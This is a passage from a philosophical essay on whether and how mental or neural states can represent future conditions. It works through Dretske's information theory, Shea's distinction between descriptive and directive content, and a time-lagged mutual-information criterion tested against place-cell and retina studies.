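Dretske's definition of 1981 nevertheless makes information about the future scarce, because it requires the condition to be certain given the signal. Suppose that the air pressure falls on 30% of days. A barometer reads low on 95% of those days and on 5% of the others, and a storm follows on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others. Suppose also that once we know whether the pressure fell, the reading tells us nothing more about the storm. Then

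P(storm) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

P(storm | low reading) = (0.3 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.1) / 0.32 = 0.72.

The reading more than doubles the probability of a storm but leaves it well below 1, so by the definition it does not carry the information that a storm is coming. Dretske lets us take some background conditions for granted when we calculate these probabilities, such as that the spring in an instrument has not broken. But the wind commonly changes and sends a storm elsewhere, and assuming that it won't ignores what makes forecasting hard. The strict definition therefore suits eclipses better than storms.

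Dretske also requires the connection to support claims about what would have happened otherwise. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in, and not about another room at the same temperature, because it would have read differently if its own room had been colder. The barometer would have read differently if there had been no storm because the pressure never fell, but not if the pressure had fallen and a later change in the wind had prevented the storm. Whether it would have read differently without a storm therefore depends on which earlier conditions we imagine to be different, a choice that does not arise in the same way when the represented condition causes the state.

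A theorist who requires only that one condition change the probability of the other can count the storm as a candidate. But the barometer carries 0.27 bits of information about the storm and 0.62 bits about the pressure. The pressure screens off the storm from the reading just as a retinal pattern screens off a dog from a brain state, and the data processing inequality holds whichever way the causes run. A rule that selects the strongest dependence therefore still selects the present pressure and not the storm. (The next section examines whether measuring covariation at different time lags can change this.)

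### The function of being caused and the function of covarying

The same choice between causation and covariation arises for theories that explain content by function. On Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents F if it has the function of being caused by F. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, proposes instead that it represents F if it has the function of covarying with F. The two theories differ on what a state represents when one cause has two effects.

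Suppose falling air pressure triggers an internal state in an animal, and that state sends it to its burrow. On Neander's theory, the state represents falling pressure, since storms never cause it. But the state presumably evolved because storms usually followed it, so on Collier's theory it can also represent the coming storm. The storms that gave the state its function followed similar states in the animal's ancestors, so the theory does not require future storms to affect the past.

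The connection need not be close to certain, either. Collier argues that natural selection favours a state that coincides with the condition often enough for the resulting behaviour to be beneficial overall. This is not always the state that carries the most information, since gathering information uses resources. If hiding takes a few minutes away from feeding and a storm in the open is usually fatal, the state could acquire its function even if most of the alarms were false. Requiring only a function of covarying is therefore less strict than Dretske's definition.

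Collier argues mainly from how we explain behaviour. When someone looks at a barometer and picks up an umbrella, we say she did so because she thought it would rain. Taking an umbrella is an appropriate response to rain, not to the position of a needle. Collier concludes that a theory of content must be able to assign as content the condition that makes the behaviour appropriate, and that Neander's theory cannot do so if this condition never causes the state.

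The umbrella example does not count directly against Neander's theory, which she offers only for perceptual states that do not involve concepts. The animal in the burrow is a fairer test, but she could reply that the animal perceives falling pressure and hides, and that storms explain why its species came to react like this. This would explain why hiding is appropriate without saying that the animal represents storms. To rule out this reply, Collier would have to show that whatever makes a behaviour appropriate must also be part of the content of the state that produces it.

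Collier accepts both the sign and what it is a sign of as content. He assigns a toad's prey-detecting cells both the content *worm-shaped thing*, which explains how the toad's visual system works, and the content *prey*, which explains why the toad snaps. If we treat the burrowing animal in the same way, its state represents both falling pressure and a coming storm. When the pressure falls but the storm turns away, the state is correct about the pressure and incorrect about the storm. This result is coherent, and we often describe instruments similarly. If a barometer reads low before a calm night, we can say that it measured the pressure correctly but gave a false warning.

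### Building "rain tomorrow" out of simpler concepts

A causal theorist can also keep the first premise but restrict it to simple concepts. Rain causes states that represent rain, and days cause states that represent days. A thinker who has these concepts and the concept of coming after can combine them into the thought that rain will fall on the day after this one. Tomorrow's rain need not cause that thought, just as no golden mountain need cause the thought of one.

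This reply explains how the thought is about rain better than it explains how the thought is about the future. A thinker can acquire the concept *later than* from pairs of events such as lightning and thunder, but both events are past by the time she has heard the thunder. To think of the rain as future, she has to place it later than *now*. It's hard to see what could cause a concept of *now*, because every experience happens in some present. The natural explanation is a rule of use, by which *now* refers to the time of whatever thought contains it, but that rule doesn't involve anything causing the concept. The reply also needs an account of how the parts combine, so that "rain after thunder" differs from "thunder after rain". Since Esfandyari's list of failures includes logical concepts, a causal theorist cannot assume that the account of *rain* extends to whatever joins the parts together.

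Composition cannot explain the content of states that have no parts. The state in a dog's brain between the bell and the food may be a single pattern of activity that the bell triggers and that makes the dog salivate. If one part of it also occurred when food was present and another marked the delay, we could treat it as a compound of *food* and *soon*. Without such parts, there are no separate causes from which to build its content, and a theorist must either deny that the state represents the coming food or find another connection between them.

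### Forecasts and directive states

A present state can also be connected with a future condition by helping to cause it. An intention to close the window, for example, leads to the window being closed if all goes well. The causal argument leaves out this possibility because its first premise covers only a state's causes, not its effects.

We can therefore distinguish a *forecast*, which has the function of matching a future condition, from a *directive state*, which has the function of bringing one about. Both can have exactly the same correlation with the future. For example, two gardens might each have an electronic box that is switched on or off at dawn. The first box measures air pressure and switches on if rain is likely by noon. The second garden is under glass, and a timer switches its box on every other day, causing the box to open a sprinkler valve. Neither box's state correlates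 perfectly with the future condition, because air pressure is sometimes misleading in the first garden and the valve sometimes sticks or leaks in the second.

| | Box that measures pressure | Box that opens the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which the box is on | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of wet soil at noon if it is on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of wet soil at noon if it is off | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mutual information with wet soil (bits) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
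| Probability of wet soil if someone switches it on at random | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Remedy if it is on and the soil stays dry | Adjust the box | Repair the valve |

Any rule that uses only the probabilities connecting the box with wet soil must give the same result for both boxes. Yet if the first box is on and the soil is dry at noon, the box was wrong, and the gardener should change how it responds to pressure. If the second box is on and the soil is dry, the box worked correctly, and the gardener should wet the soil. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, cites a similar contrast that Michael Smith drew in 1987. A person who perceives that something has not happened will normally stop believing that it has, but a desire for it tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about.

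Switching the boxes on by hand does distinguish them, as the fifth row of the table shows. Turning on the first box has no effect on the weather, whereas turning on the second wets the soil. But causal influence alone does not make a state directive. A student who expects to fail an exam may become so anxious that she does fail. Her expectation caused the failure but is still a forecast, because its job was not to make her fail. Whether a state is a forecast or a directive therefore depends on its job, which neither its correlations nor its effects determine on their own.

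### Maloney's theory

In 1994 the philosopher J. Christopher Maloney proposed that the content of every simple mental representation depends partly on what the representation controls. The content lies in the overlap between two sets of properties, those the representation correlates with and those it controls. For example, suppose that dogs and foxes both trigger a state, and that the state controls behaviour suited to dogs and cats, such as stroking. Only dogs belong to both sets, so the state is in error when a fox triggers it. Unlike Dretske, Maloney does not require the correlations to be lawful.

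An agent's future therefore helps to determine what her present states represent, even when they do not represent the future. A state might represent a dog that is here now, and do so partly because of how the agent will treat dogs later. This creates a difficulty, because if the state represents a dog partly because she will go on to stroke dogs, the fact that it represents a dog can hardly be the full explanation of why she strokes them. A defender could appeal instead to what the agent is now disposed to do, but then the content would no longer depend on what actually happens later.

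Adding control does not separate forecasts from directive states either. A forecast of rain also controls behaviour, because it makes people take umbrellas. If a theory requires every simple representation to have both correlations and control, we still have to ask whether the state relies on a particular future condition or produces it.

### Shea's account of descriptive and directive content

Shea makes this question the basis of his distinction between *descriptive* content, which is correct when it matches how things are, and *directive* content, which is satisfied when a condition comes about. His account starts from *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that have become stable through evolution, learning or their contribution to the system's survival. An internal state has content if its correlation with some condition C directly explains how the system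 achieves these outcomes. The state has the directive content *produce C* if the explanation is that it causes C. It has the descriptive content *C obtains* if the explanation is that C obtains when the state occurs, and this explanation does not depend on the state's causing C.

The last qualification prevents successful directives from also counting as forecasts. A state that directs an animal to get sugar raises the probability that it will get sugar, and the sugar helps explain why the state has persisted. On a purely probabilistic theory, the state would therefore count as a sign of coming sugar. Shea excludes this case because the sugar helps explain the state's persistence only through the state's role in producing it.

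Shea's account allows descriptive content to concern the future. The condition only has to be likely to hold by the time the system acts on the state, and it does not have to cause the state. Shea imagines a frog whose retinal cells respond to patches of light that attract flies. The light comes before the flies, but the cells could still represent where the flies are, because the correlation with flies explains how the frog feeds.

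One state can have both directive and descriptive content about the same future condition. When a person raises her right arm to the side, other parts of the motor system respond to the motor command by tensing muscles in her legs and pelvis, before any sensation has returned from the arm. The command has the directive content *raise the arm* because its role is to cause that movement. It also has the descriptive content that the arm will shortly be raised, because the balancing response depends on the arm rising. Shea argues that this response would work just as well if the command had merely detected some other sign that the arm was about to rise. If someone holds the arm down, the command is unsatisfied as a directive and false as a forecast. Freeing the arm would remedy the first failure, and relaxing the legs would remedy the second.

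In other cases the two contents belong to separate states. In some models of movement, a copy of the motor command goes to a mechanism that predicts the movement's outcome. The system compares this prediction with the desired result. If they differ, it adjusts the command rather than the desired result, before any feedback arrives. Shea takes the command to be purely directive and the prediction to be descriptive, though both concern the future.

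The same state can also change its role. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are each active when the rat is at a particular location. Shea supposes, for illustration, that the cell for the next location on a planned route becomes active as a target, and that the rat moves to reduce the difference between the target and its current position. The cell then has the directive content *move to this location*. When the rat arrives and its senses activate the same cell, the content is *I am at this location*. Averaging the cell's correlations over both uses would hide this difference.

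Other theorists hope to distinguish descriptive from directive states with less reliance on function. Imogen Dickie requires a directive state to stop prompting behaviour once the system detects that its goal has been reached. Shea considers this too demanding, since many motor commands run their course without such a check, and it would also exclude the timer-driven box in the greenhouse. Kevin Zollman's proposal is closer to a covariation theory. He classifies a state as descriptive if it carries more information about the world than about the system's own acts, and as directive if it carries more about the acts. This separates the two garden boxes once we look beyond wet soil, because the first is closely tied to the air pressure and the second to the opening of the valve. But Shea objects that this comparison misses the descriptive content of the command to raise an arm. The command is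 tied far more closely to an act than to any earlier condition in the world, and this close tie is why it can serve as a forecast for the leg muscles.

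## The time-shifted criterion

Neuroscientists test whether a neuron's firing reflects something that has just happened or something about to happen by comparing the firing with the same condition at a series of earlier and later times. This method suggests a rule about content, the *time-shifted criterion*, according to which a state represents a condition at the time lag where the two covary most strongly. If a state covaries more strongly with tomorrow's rain than with today's, it represents tomorrow's. The rule requires only statistical dependence, so it doesn't matter that future rain cannot cause a present state.

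### How to find the lag

Let S_t be the state at time t, and let X_{t+τ} be the condition a time τ later. A negative τ refers to the past. The mutual information at that lag is

I(S_t; X_{t+τ}) = Σ P(s, x) log₂ [P(s, x) / (P(s) P(x))].

The sum runs over every pair of a state value s and a condition value x, and P(s, x) is the probability that the state has value s at time t and the condition has value x at time t + τ. The sum equals H(S) − H(S | X) but is easier to calculate from a recording. The criterion selects the τ that maximizes the sum.

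In practice, a researcher records the state and the condition together for a long time, pairs the state at each moment with the condition a fixed lag later, and counts how often each pair of values occurs to estimate the information the state carries about the condition. She repeats the calculation for other lags to find where the estimate peaks. With an artificial network, she can train a separate probe for each lag. Chance coincidences in a finite recording make the estimate slightly positive even when the state and the condition are independent, so she also shuffles the recording to measure how much information appears by chance.

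This comparison avoids one fault of the rules that favour common conditions. If rain is equally likely every day, then before we look at the state we are equally uncertain about today's rain and tomorrow's, so neither has an advantage. This equality is not guaranteed when we compare two different conditions, such as rain and air pressure.

### Place cells and the rat's position a moment later

The best-known use of the method is on place cells in the rat's hippocampus. A place cell fires when the rat is in a particular area, called the cell's *place field*. Muller, Kubie and Ranck (1987), in *Spatial firing patterns of hippocampal complex-spike cells in a fixed environment*, tracked a rat with a television camera and a computer while recording from single cells. Early place-field maps like theirs matched each spike with the rat's position at the instant the cell fired.

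Muller and Kubie (1989), in *The firing of hippocampal place cells predicts the future position of freely moving rats*, shifted place-cell spikes in time relative to the record of the rat's position and scored the resulting map at each shift on three measures of spatial quality. The map scored best when they matched each spike with the rat's position about 120 milliseconds later. They concluded that the firing predicts where the rat is about to be.

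A wrong lag blurs the map of where a cell fires. A rat running at 40 centimetres per second covers about 5 centimetres in 120 milliseconds. If a cell fires for the place that the rat will reach 120 milliseconds later, its spikes fall about 5 centimetres west of that place on eastward runs and 5 centimetres east of it on westward runs. A map based on the rat's present position merges the two groups into one wide field. Plotting each spike at the rat's position 120 milliseconds later brings them together.

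*Nonlocal Spatiotemporal Representation in the Hippocampus of Freely Flying Bats* (Dotson, 2022) reports a larger effect in a faster animal. Activity in the bats' hippocampal region CA1 mostly reflected positions other than the bat's current one, up to several metres away. Some of these positions were ahead of the bat and others behind it, so the results don't point to a single forward lag like the one Muller and Kubie found.

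### Different lags within one rhythm

While a rat moves, electrical activity in its hippocampus rises and falls six to ten times a second in a pattern called the theta rhythm. O'Keefe and Recce (1993), in *Phase Relationship Between Hippocampal Place Units and the EEG Theta Rhythm*, found that a place cell begins firing at a particular phase of this rhythm as the rat enters the cell's field, then fires a little earlier in each cycle as the rat crosses it.

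Across many cells, this produces a sweep. The first cells to fire in a cycle have fields behind the rat or close to it, and later ones have fields further and further ahead. Itskov, Pastalkova and colleagues (2008), in *Theta-Mediated Dynamics of Spatial Information in Hippocampus*, showed that in a two-dimensional environment, firing at different phases matches positions the rat has already passed or has yet to reach. The best lag therefore depends on the phase of the cycle.

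This gives Muller and Kubie's result another interpretation. Parra-Barrero and Cheng (2023), in *Learning to predict future locations with internally generated theta sequences*, suggest that each sweep starts at the rat's present position and runs forward. A cell then fires early in the cycle when the rat is at the cell's true location, and late in the cycle when the rat is still approaching it. Pooling all the spikes therefore puts the centre of the measured field a little before the true location. In their model this gap is about 160 milliseconds, close to the 120 milliseconds Muller and Kubie measured, but firing at the start of the measured field corresponds to positions much further ahead. On this view the 120 milliseconds is an average over spikes that match the present and spikes that match a more distant future, and it need not be the lag of anything the cell represents.

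The same shift can mislead in the other direction when a researcher uses the measured fields to decode where a sweep begins. The cells for the rat's present position have measured fields centred behind it, so the sweep will seem to begin behind the rat even if it doesn't. Parra-Barrero and Cheng think a decoding artefact may partly explain why earlier studies found sweeps starting in the past.

A theorist could apply the criterion to each phase separately and treat early and late spikes as different states. But the criterion does not require this, and Itskov and colleagues describe two views of what the phases are. Phase may be an explicit code for position, or its relation to position may be a by-product of how information flows through the hippocampus during each cycle. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* favours the first view, noting that sweeps do not occur when a rat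 is on a running wheel and inferring that phase lets the rat distinguish anticipating a place from being there. The wheel result shows that running alone does not produce sweeps, but it leaves open whether the rest of the brain treats early and late spikes differently.

Running speed causes a further difficulty. Parra-Barrero and Cheng had earlier found that a sweep extends to the place the rat would reach after a fixed time if it ran at its typical speed for that part of the track, whatever its speed on the current lap. Suppose the fixed time is half a second and the rat usually runs at 60 centimetres per second. The sweep ends 30 centimetres ahead. On a slow lap at 30 centimetres per second, the rat takes a full second to get there. The firing matches a position that depends on where the rat is now and how fast it has typically run there before, so no constant lag fits across laps. A scan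 over lags could not have found this pattern, because someone first had to think of using typical speed.

The mechanism that makes a cell fire also matters. In some models, each place cell fires because growing external input overcomes a rhythmic inhibition, and Parra-Barrero and Cheng doubt that such cells can truly predict anything, since their activity always depends on present input. In their own model, the cells form a chain before the rat first sees the track. Input about the rat's position arrives only at the start of each cycle, and activity then spreads along the chain without it. Both kinds of model produce firing that runs ahead of the rat, and if they produced the same lag curve, the criterion would have to treat them alike.

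At a fork, a sweep may follow a branch that the rat does not go on to take. The review *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* reports that the firing runs ahead along one branch at a time and can switch between left and right on alternate theta cycles, and that this alternation does not reliably predict which branch the rat will take. The time-shifted criterion measures covariation with what happens next. If it assigns left sweeps the content *I will be in the left branch*, and likewise for the right, about half of these sweeps are errors, even though the rat makes no mistake in considering both branches before choosing one.

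### Predictive information in the retina

In *Predictive information in a sensory population*, Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2015) ran a lag scan on neurons that receive their input almost directly from the world. They kept a piece of salamander retina alive on a grid of 252 electrodes, showed it a dark bar moving across a screen, and recorded from the ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain. The bar moved as if a spring pulled it towards the centre while random kicks changed its speed, so its path was partly predictable. The internal state was which cells in a small group fired, and which stayed silent, within a sixtieth of a second.

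The pattern carried the most information about where the bar had been some 80 milliseconds earlier, which is roughly how long the retina takes to respond. It also carried information about where the bar would be next, but so does any record of a smoothly moving object's position.

Palmer and colleagues asked how much information about the future the cells could have carried at most. The bar's current position and velocity contain all the available information about its future path. A group of cells that carries only a few bits about position and velocity can therefore carry only a limited amount of information about the future, and that amount depends on which bits it keeps. In one of their calculations, two ways of recording the past each use 0.42 bits. The one that is more precise about position yields 0.40 bits about the bar's position and velocity a sixtieth of a second later, while the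 one that is more precise about velocity yields 0.18.

Measuring how much the cells' activity revealed about the future required many different pasts that led to the same future. Segments of a simulated ten-million-step path that ended in the same two positions were joined to a shared continuation, which gave 30 futures with 100 pasts each. One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits about the past. The most efficient possible code with that much information about the past would carry 0.097 bits about the future, and the group reached 98% of this limit, with a margin of error of 39 percentage points. Each of the 53 cells belonged to at least one group near the limit. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the margin is wide and, with so many possible groups, a few would probably look efficient by luck. On the whole, though, the retina does seem to favour information that helps with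 prediction.

If it does, the time-shifted criterion gives an odd result. The peak is 80 milliseconds in the past, so the criterion implies that the cells represent where the bar was, even if they predict almost as well as physics allows. A delay in the input shifts the peak towards the past, however selectively the system keeps information that is useful for prediction.

### The pressure and rain example

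A simpler case shows what the criterion can decide. Suppose that air pressure is low on half of all days, independently from one day to the next. An animal has an internal state S that is on or off, and S matches the day's pressure 90% of the time, being on when the pressure is low. Rain falls on 80% of the days that follow low pressure and on 10% of those that follow high pressure. Then

P(rain tomorrow | S on) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

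P(rain tomorrow | S off) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.

Rain falls on 45% of days overall, so the uncertainty about rain on a given day is 0.99 bits. Knowing S reduces this to an average of 0.75 bits, so S carries 0.24 bits of information about tomorrow's rain. Today's rain depends on yesterday's pressure, which is independent of S. The table gives the mutual information between today's state and each condition, in bits.

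| | Yesterday | Today | Tomorrow | Day after tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Air pressure | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

If we already know that S represents rain, we can scan the first row and correctly conclude that it represents tomorrow's rain. But across the whole table, S carries the most information about today's pressure, more than twice as much as it carries about tomorrow's rain. We can therefore use the criterion to find which time a state is about once we have chosen the variable, but not to choose the variable. Muller and Kubie chose theirs before they started, by plotting every spike against the rat's position.

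### Why a complete precursor never loses

Pressure wins because it is a *precursor* of rain, a present condition from which we can predict a future one. Call a precursor complete if it screens off the future condition from the state, as pressure does here. The data processing inequality then ensures that the state carries at least as much information about the precursor Z as about the future condition X. The gap is

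I(S; Z) − I(S; X) = I(S; Z | X).

In the example, this is 0.53 − 0.24 = 0.29 bits, the information the pressure still gives us about the state once we know whether it rained.

A future condition ties with its precursor only when this gap is zero, meaning that the future condition preserves everything the state carries about the precursor. If low pressure always brought rain and high pressure never did, we could work out today's pressure from tomorrow's rain, and both would score 0.53 bits. The two can also tie when the future condition loses some detail about the precursor, provided the state never carried that detail. Suppose a bell sounds at one of two pitches, food always follows it, and food never comes without it. The food's arrival doesn't show which pitch sounded, but if a dog's state responds the same way to both pitches, the state doesn't carry that detail either. The food's arrival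 can then match the precursor's score but not exceed it.

Directive states are an exception. If a state helps bring about the future condition, it is one of that condition's precursors, so there may be no outside condition that screens off the future condition from it.

The same argument explains when a scan can peak in the future. Suppose the present value of a variable is a complete precursor of its later values, so that its earlier history adds nothing to the prediction. Then a state that depends only on the variable's past and present, and does not influence its future, cannot carry more information about a later value than about the present one. The peak can move into the future only if the present value leaves out something that helps with prediction, such as the velocity of a bar or the pressure that comes before rain. A precursor that includes the missing part then scores at least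 as high as the future condition.

Chen, Chen and Chan (2017) found this pattern in *Characterization of Predictive Behavior of a Retina by Mutual Information*. They showed bullfrog retinas flashes of light at irregular intervals and measured, at different lags, the mutual information between the cells' firing and interval length. In one condition, the intervals had a hidden rate of change, so they tended to keep getting longer or keep getting shorter for a while. In the other, each interval depended only on the one before it and on chance. The two series had the same average and spread, and successive intervals stayed similar for about as long in both.

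The peak usually lay in the past. It moved into the future only with the hidden rate of change, and only once the intervals stayed similar for long enough, on the order of seconds. Chen and colleagues also simulated an ideal retina given both the interval and its rate of change. Its peaks lay in the future and were lower the further ahead it predicted. At some lags its output carried more information about a later interval than the present interval did, which would be impossible if the present interval were a complete precursor. The interval and its rate of change together are a complete precursor, and the output would carry more information about that pair than about the later interval. The measured signals carried under 5% of the available information, so the positions of the peaks are better evidence than their heights.

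Chen and colleagues regard a peak in the future as a sign of real prediction, because a state can have one only by discarding details that matter now but not later. They note that even a passive sensor carries some information about the future. By their standard, the salamander cells in the moving-bar experiment were not predicting in this stronger sense, even though they came close to Palmer and colleagues' limit. *Synergy in the encoding of a moving bar by a retina* (Chen, Lin and Chen, 2020) later reported that some ganglion cells in the bullfrog retina had peaks in the future and others in the past.

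An early response may also have a simple cause. *Distinct inhibitory connectivity motifs could trigger distinct forms of anticipation in the retinal network* (2026) models a bar moving across a retina at constant speed. If the cells only excite one another, the response always peaks after the bar has passed. Inhibition can cut the response short, which weakens it and makes it peak earlier, sometimes before the bar arrives. In the model, then, a response can come early without any part of the network computing the bar's future position. However, the time of the strongest response is not the same as the lag with the most information.

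Researchers can sometimes separate a precursor from the future condition by experiment. In *Hippocampal place cells encode intended destination, and not a discriminative stimulus* (Ainge, 2012), rats in a T-shaped maze learned that one kind of light (flashing, for example) meant food in one arm and another kind meant food in the opposite arm. Place-cell firing before the turn followed the rat's intended destination and not the light. This rules out the light but not the rat's intention, which also exists before the turn. If the firing depends on the destination only through the intention, the intention will score at least as high as the destination. In another maze, where different routes led to the same goal, firing on the shared stretches differed with the route, so "destination" may not be the right description in every task.

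### Outcomes with many precursors

A future condition can do better than any single precursor when many different precursors lead to it. Suppose a dog's food may follow a bell, a light or footsteps. Each cue occurs on a sixth of occasions, never together with another, so half of all occasions have no cue. An internal state S occurs on 90% of occasions with a cue and 10% of those without. Food follows 80% of cues and comes on 10% of the other occasions.

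| Condition | Probability given S | Mutual information with S (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Food, shortly afterwards | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Bell, light or footsteps | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Food scores higher than the bell on both measures, and the light and the footsteps score the same as the bell. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the bell alone is not a complete precursor. When the bell is silent, the light or the footsteps can still connect the state with the food. The complete precursor is the presence of any cue, and it scores higher than the food. The food is in the same position as the snake in Dretske's argument about many routes, and a critic can again say that the state represents the disjunction of the cues.

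A highest-probability rule, the kind that Roche and Sober call T5, can favour the food even over the disjunction. Given the state, food is more probable than a cue whenever food without a cue is more probable than a cue without food. In the table, these two probabilities are 0.01 and 0.18, so a cue is more probable. But suppose that food always follows a cue and also comes on half of the occasions without one. Given the state, the probability of food is then 0.95, against 0.90 for a cue, so the rule selects the food. It does so because food now arrives so often, on three quarters of all occasions, even though the information that the state carries about food has fallen from 0.24 bits to 0.17.

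### Slow changes, several peaks and the choice of recording

The scan also becomes less decisive when conditions change slowly. Suppose the animal that responds to air pressure now lives where pressure stays the same from one day to the next 90% of the time. The state still carries 0.24 bits about tomorrow's rain, but it also carries 0.15 bits about today's rain and 0.15 about the rain on the day after tomorrow. If pressure persists 99% of the time, the figures are 0.23 for today, 0.24 for tomorrow and 0.23 for the day after. The peak is still at tomorrow, but chance variation in a few months of daily records could easily move it. It is also hard to believe that a difference of a hundredth of a bit determines what the state represents.

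A broad peak might justify a vaguer content, such as *rain around now*. That would suit some states, since an animal that stays in its burrow for three days doesn't need to know which day will be wet. But the peak's breadth depends on how slowly the weather changes as well as on how the state responds to it. The same animal would have a broader peak in a place with more settled weather.

Repetition produces several peaks. If flashes come at exactly regular intervals, a state that matches the next flash matches the one after it and the last one equally well. A rat running laps of a circular track in one direction at constant speed creates the same problem. If each lap takes ten seconds, its position 120 milliseconds from now is also its position 9.88 seconds ago. Every lag fits equally well, because the rat's position now determines its position at any other time. The peak that Muller and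 Kubie found depended on the rats moving freely and changing speed and direction.

The result therefore depends on what the animal does or sees during the recording. In the bullfrog experiment, changing the pattern of flashes moved the peak from the past to the future in the same retina. On the time-shifted criterion, the firing would represent a past interval in one five-minute session and a future one in the next. A defender could calculate the information from the conditions in which the species evolved or the animal learned. This would make the content stable, but the defender would have to say which of those conditions count and in what proportions, and the lag formula doesn't determine either. A longer record also wouldn't help with a condition that never changed during it, because there would be no peak at any lag.

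## Permanent conditions and the counterfactual criterion

A person catching a ball relies on how fast things fall, which is nearly constant on Earth, and something in her brain plausibly represents that rate. But a brain state cannot covary with gravity while gravity stays the same, so searching across time lags will not reveal a correlation between them, and neither will any other comparison of what actually happens.

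### Why a permanent condition carries no information

Let X be a *permanent condition*, one that holds at every moment of a system's life, so that P(X) = 1. Its uncertainty is

H(X) = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Because a permanent condition X never varies, its mutual information with any internal state S is zero, I(S; X) = 0, as with the rigid bodies described earlier. This holds even though P(X | S) = 1 for every state that ever occurs.

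Dretske imagines eight employees who draw lots for an unpleasant job and send their employer a memo with the name "Herman" on it. The draw reduces eight equally likely possibilities to one, which generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the memo carries all 3 if it names the person chosen. If Herman were the firm's only employee, the choice would generate log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and a blank sheet of paper would carry as much information about it as the memo.

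The probabilistic rules for content therefore assign a permanent condition to no state or to far too many:

| S represents X if | Verdict when X is permanent |
|---|---|
| P(X given S) = 1 and P(X) < 1 | No state represents X |
| P(X given S) = 1 | Every state represents X |
| S raises the probability of X | No state represents X |
| X is more probable given S than any rival is | Every state that makes no rival certain represents X |
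| P(S given X) = 1 | Only states that always occur represent X |
| S is more probable given X than given any rival | No state, if some rival raises the probability of S |
| X has the highest mutual information with S | No state, if some rival has any |

A state that always occurs does no better than the others, because its probability is 1 given any condition, so by the fifth rule it represents everything that happens. Usher's rule, as Artiga and Sebastián formulate it, also excludes permanent conditions, because a permanent condition is equally probable given every state.

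A very common condition differs from a permanent one because it is sometimes absent, and a signal can indicate that absence. Suppose a building is free of fire on 999 days in a thousand. A perfect alarm carries only 0.011 bits a day about fire on average, but on the day it sounds it carries log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. Dretske bases content on the information each signal carries rather than on the average, because only individual signals have content. A permanent condition is never absent, so no signal can carry the information that it is.

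### Necessary truths

Some conditions, such as 3 being the cube root of 27, hold in every possible situation. Such a fact generates no information, and Dretske accepts the odd consequence that any signal carries the zero bits needed to know it. Hearing it from Bubba, the village idiot in Dretske's example, would then be as good as having a proof. Dretske describes three ways to avoid this result, but he is concerned with knowledge, and his solutions work less well for mental content.

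Roche and Sober exclude degrees of belief from a probabilistic theory of content, because degrees of belief already have content and so cannot explain it. On their view, then, the probabilities cannot measure someone's confidence. If they did, Bubba's word could carry information, but only for a person who trusts him and was not already certain.

We could also judge Bubba by everything he might say on any topic, so that if he is usually wrong, he conveys nothing about cube roots even when he is right. But to count his errors, we need to know what each of his statements means, and for an internal state, that is what a theory of content has to explain. A pocket calculator raises a similar difficulty. Its cube-root key gives 3 for 27, 4 for 64 and 5 for 125, so the display covaries with the number entered. The cube-root relation explains this pattern, but the display doesn't covary with that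 relation because the relation never changes.

In 1981, Dretske restricted the theory to contingent facts, those that might have been otherwise. Other causal theorists make a similar concession about mathematics. The addition function cannot cause anything, so they offer their conditions as sufficient but not necessary for content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that symbols such as "+" may get their meaning from their relations to other symbols.

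The restriction also excludes some scientific discoveries. A blog post, The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, points out that on Dretske's definition nothing can carry the information that water is H₂O, since that too has a probability of 1. The post proposes that the fact need not be uncertain beforehand, as long as the receiver can't derive it. But the probability is still 1 given any signal, so a knock at the door would inform anyone ignorant of chemistry that water is H₂O. A further amendment requires that the receiver be able to infer the fact from the signal and what she already knows. This rules out the knock but presupposes a thinker who draws inferences, and her states already have content.

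### Conditions that make measurement possible

When we calculate how much information a voltmeter's reading carries, we assume that the stiffness of its spring stays constant. Dretske calls such fixed circumstances *channel conditions* and admits that the choice of what to assume is partly pragmatic.

The choice can affect what an instrument measures. The height of a column of mercury may depend on both temperature and air pressure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can use the same column as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. The height varies only with temperature if pressure is constant, and only with pressure if temperature is constant. Similarly, a spring scale carries information about mass because gravity is constant, and we would not normally say that the scale represents gravity.

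That seems right for a spring scale, but it does not settle the case of the person catching a ball. The question there is whether gravity is only a channel condition for her brain or is also something her brain represents. Treating every permanent condition as a channel condition would assume the answer.

Dretske describes a test that can help with a similar question. A child learns the concept of water from samples that all contain oxygen atoms, so the presence of oxygen never varies during the lessons. To find out whether she has learned to recognise water or oxygen, we can show her rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If she does not call them water, she did not learn to respond to oxygen. No record of the lessons could have shown this, because the answer depends on how she would respond to samples the lessons left out.

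### The counterfactual criterion

The *counterfactual criterion* applies this idea to content. It holds that what a state represents depends on what the state would do if the condition were different. Suppose a museum keeps a storeroom at exactly 20 °C and hangs two thermometers there, one working and the other stuck at 20. Both carry zero bits of information about the temperature. But if the room had been at 22 °C, the working thermometer would have read 22.

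The information-theoretic measure of this difference is channel *capacity*, the highest mutual information a channel could achieve with any assignment of probabilities to the conditions. If the working thermometer can distinguish four temperatures without error, its capacity for those temperatures is 2 bits, even in a room where only one of them ever occurs. The stuck thermometer has a capacity of zero.

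In its simplest form, the criterion says that S represents X only if S would not have occurred had X not held. This test can't distinguish states that represent a necessary truth, such as "3 is the cube root of 27", from states that don't. On the standard account, a conditional with an impossible antecedent is automatically true, so every state passes. If we disallow such conditionals, no state passes. The criterion therefore helps only with permanent conditions that could have been different.

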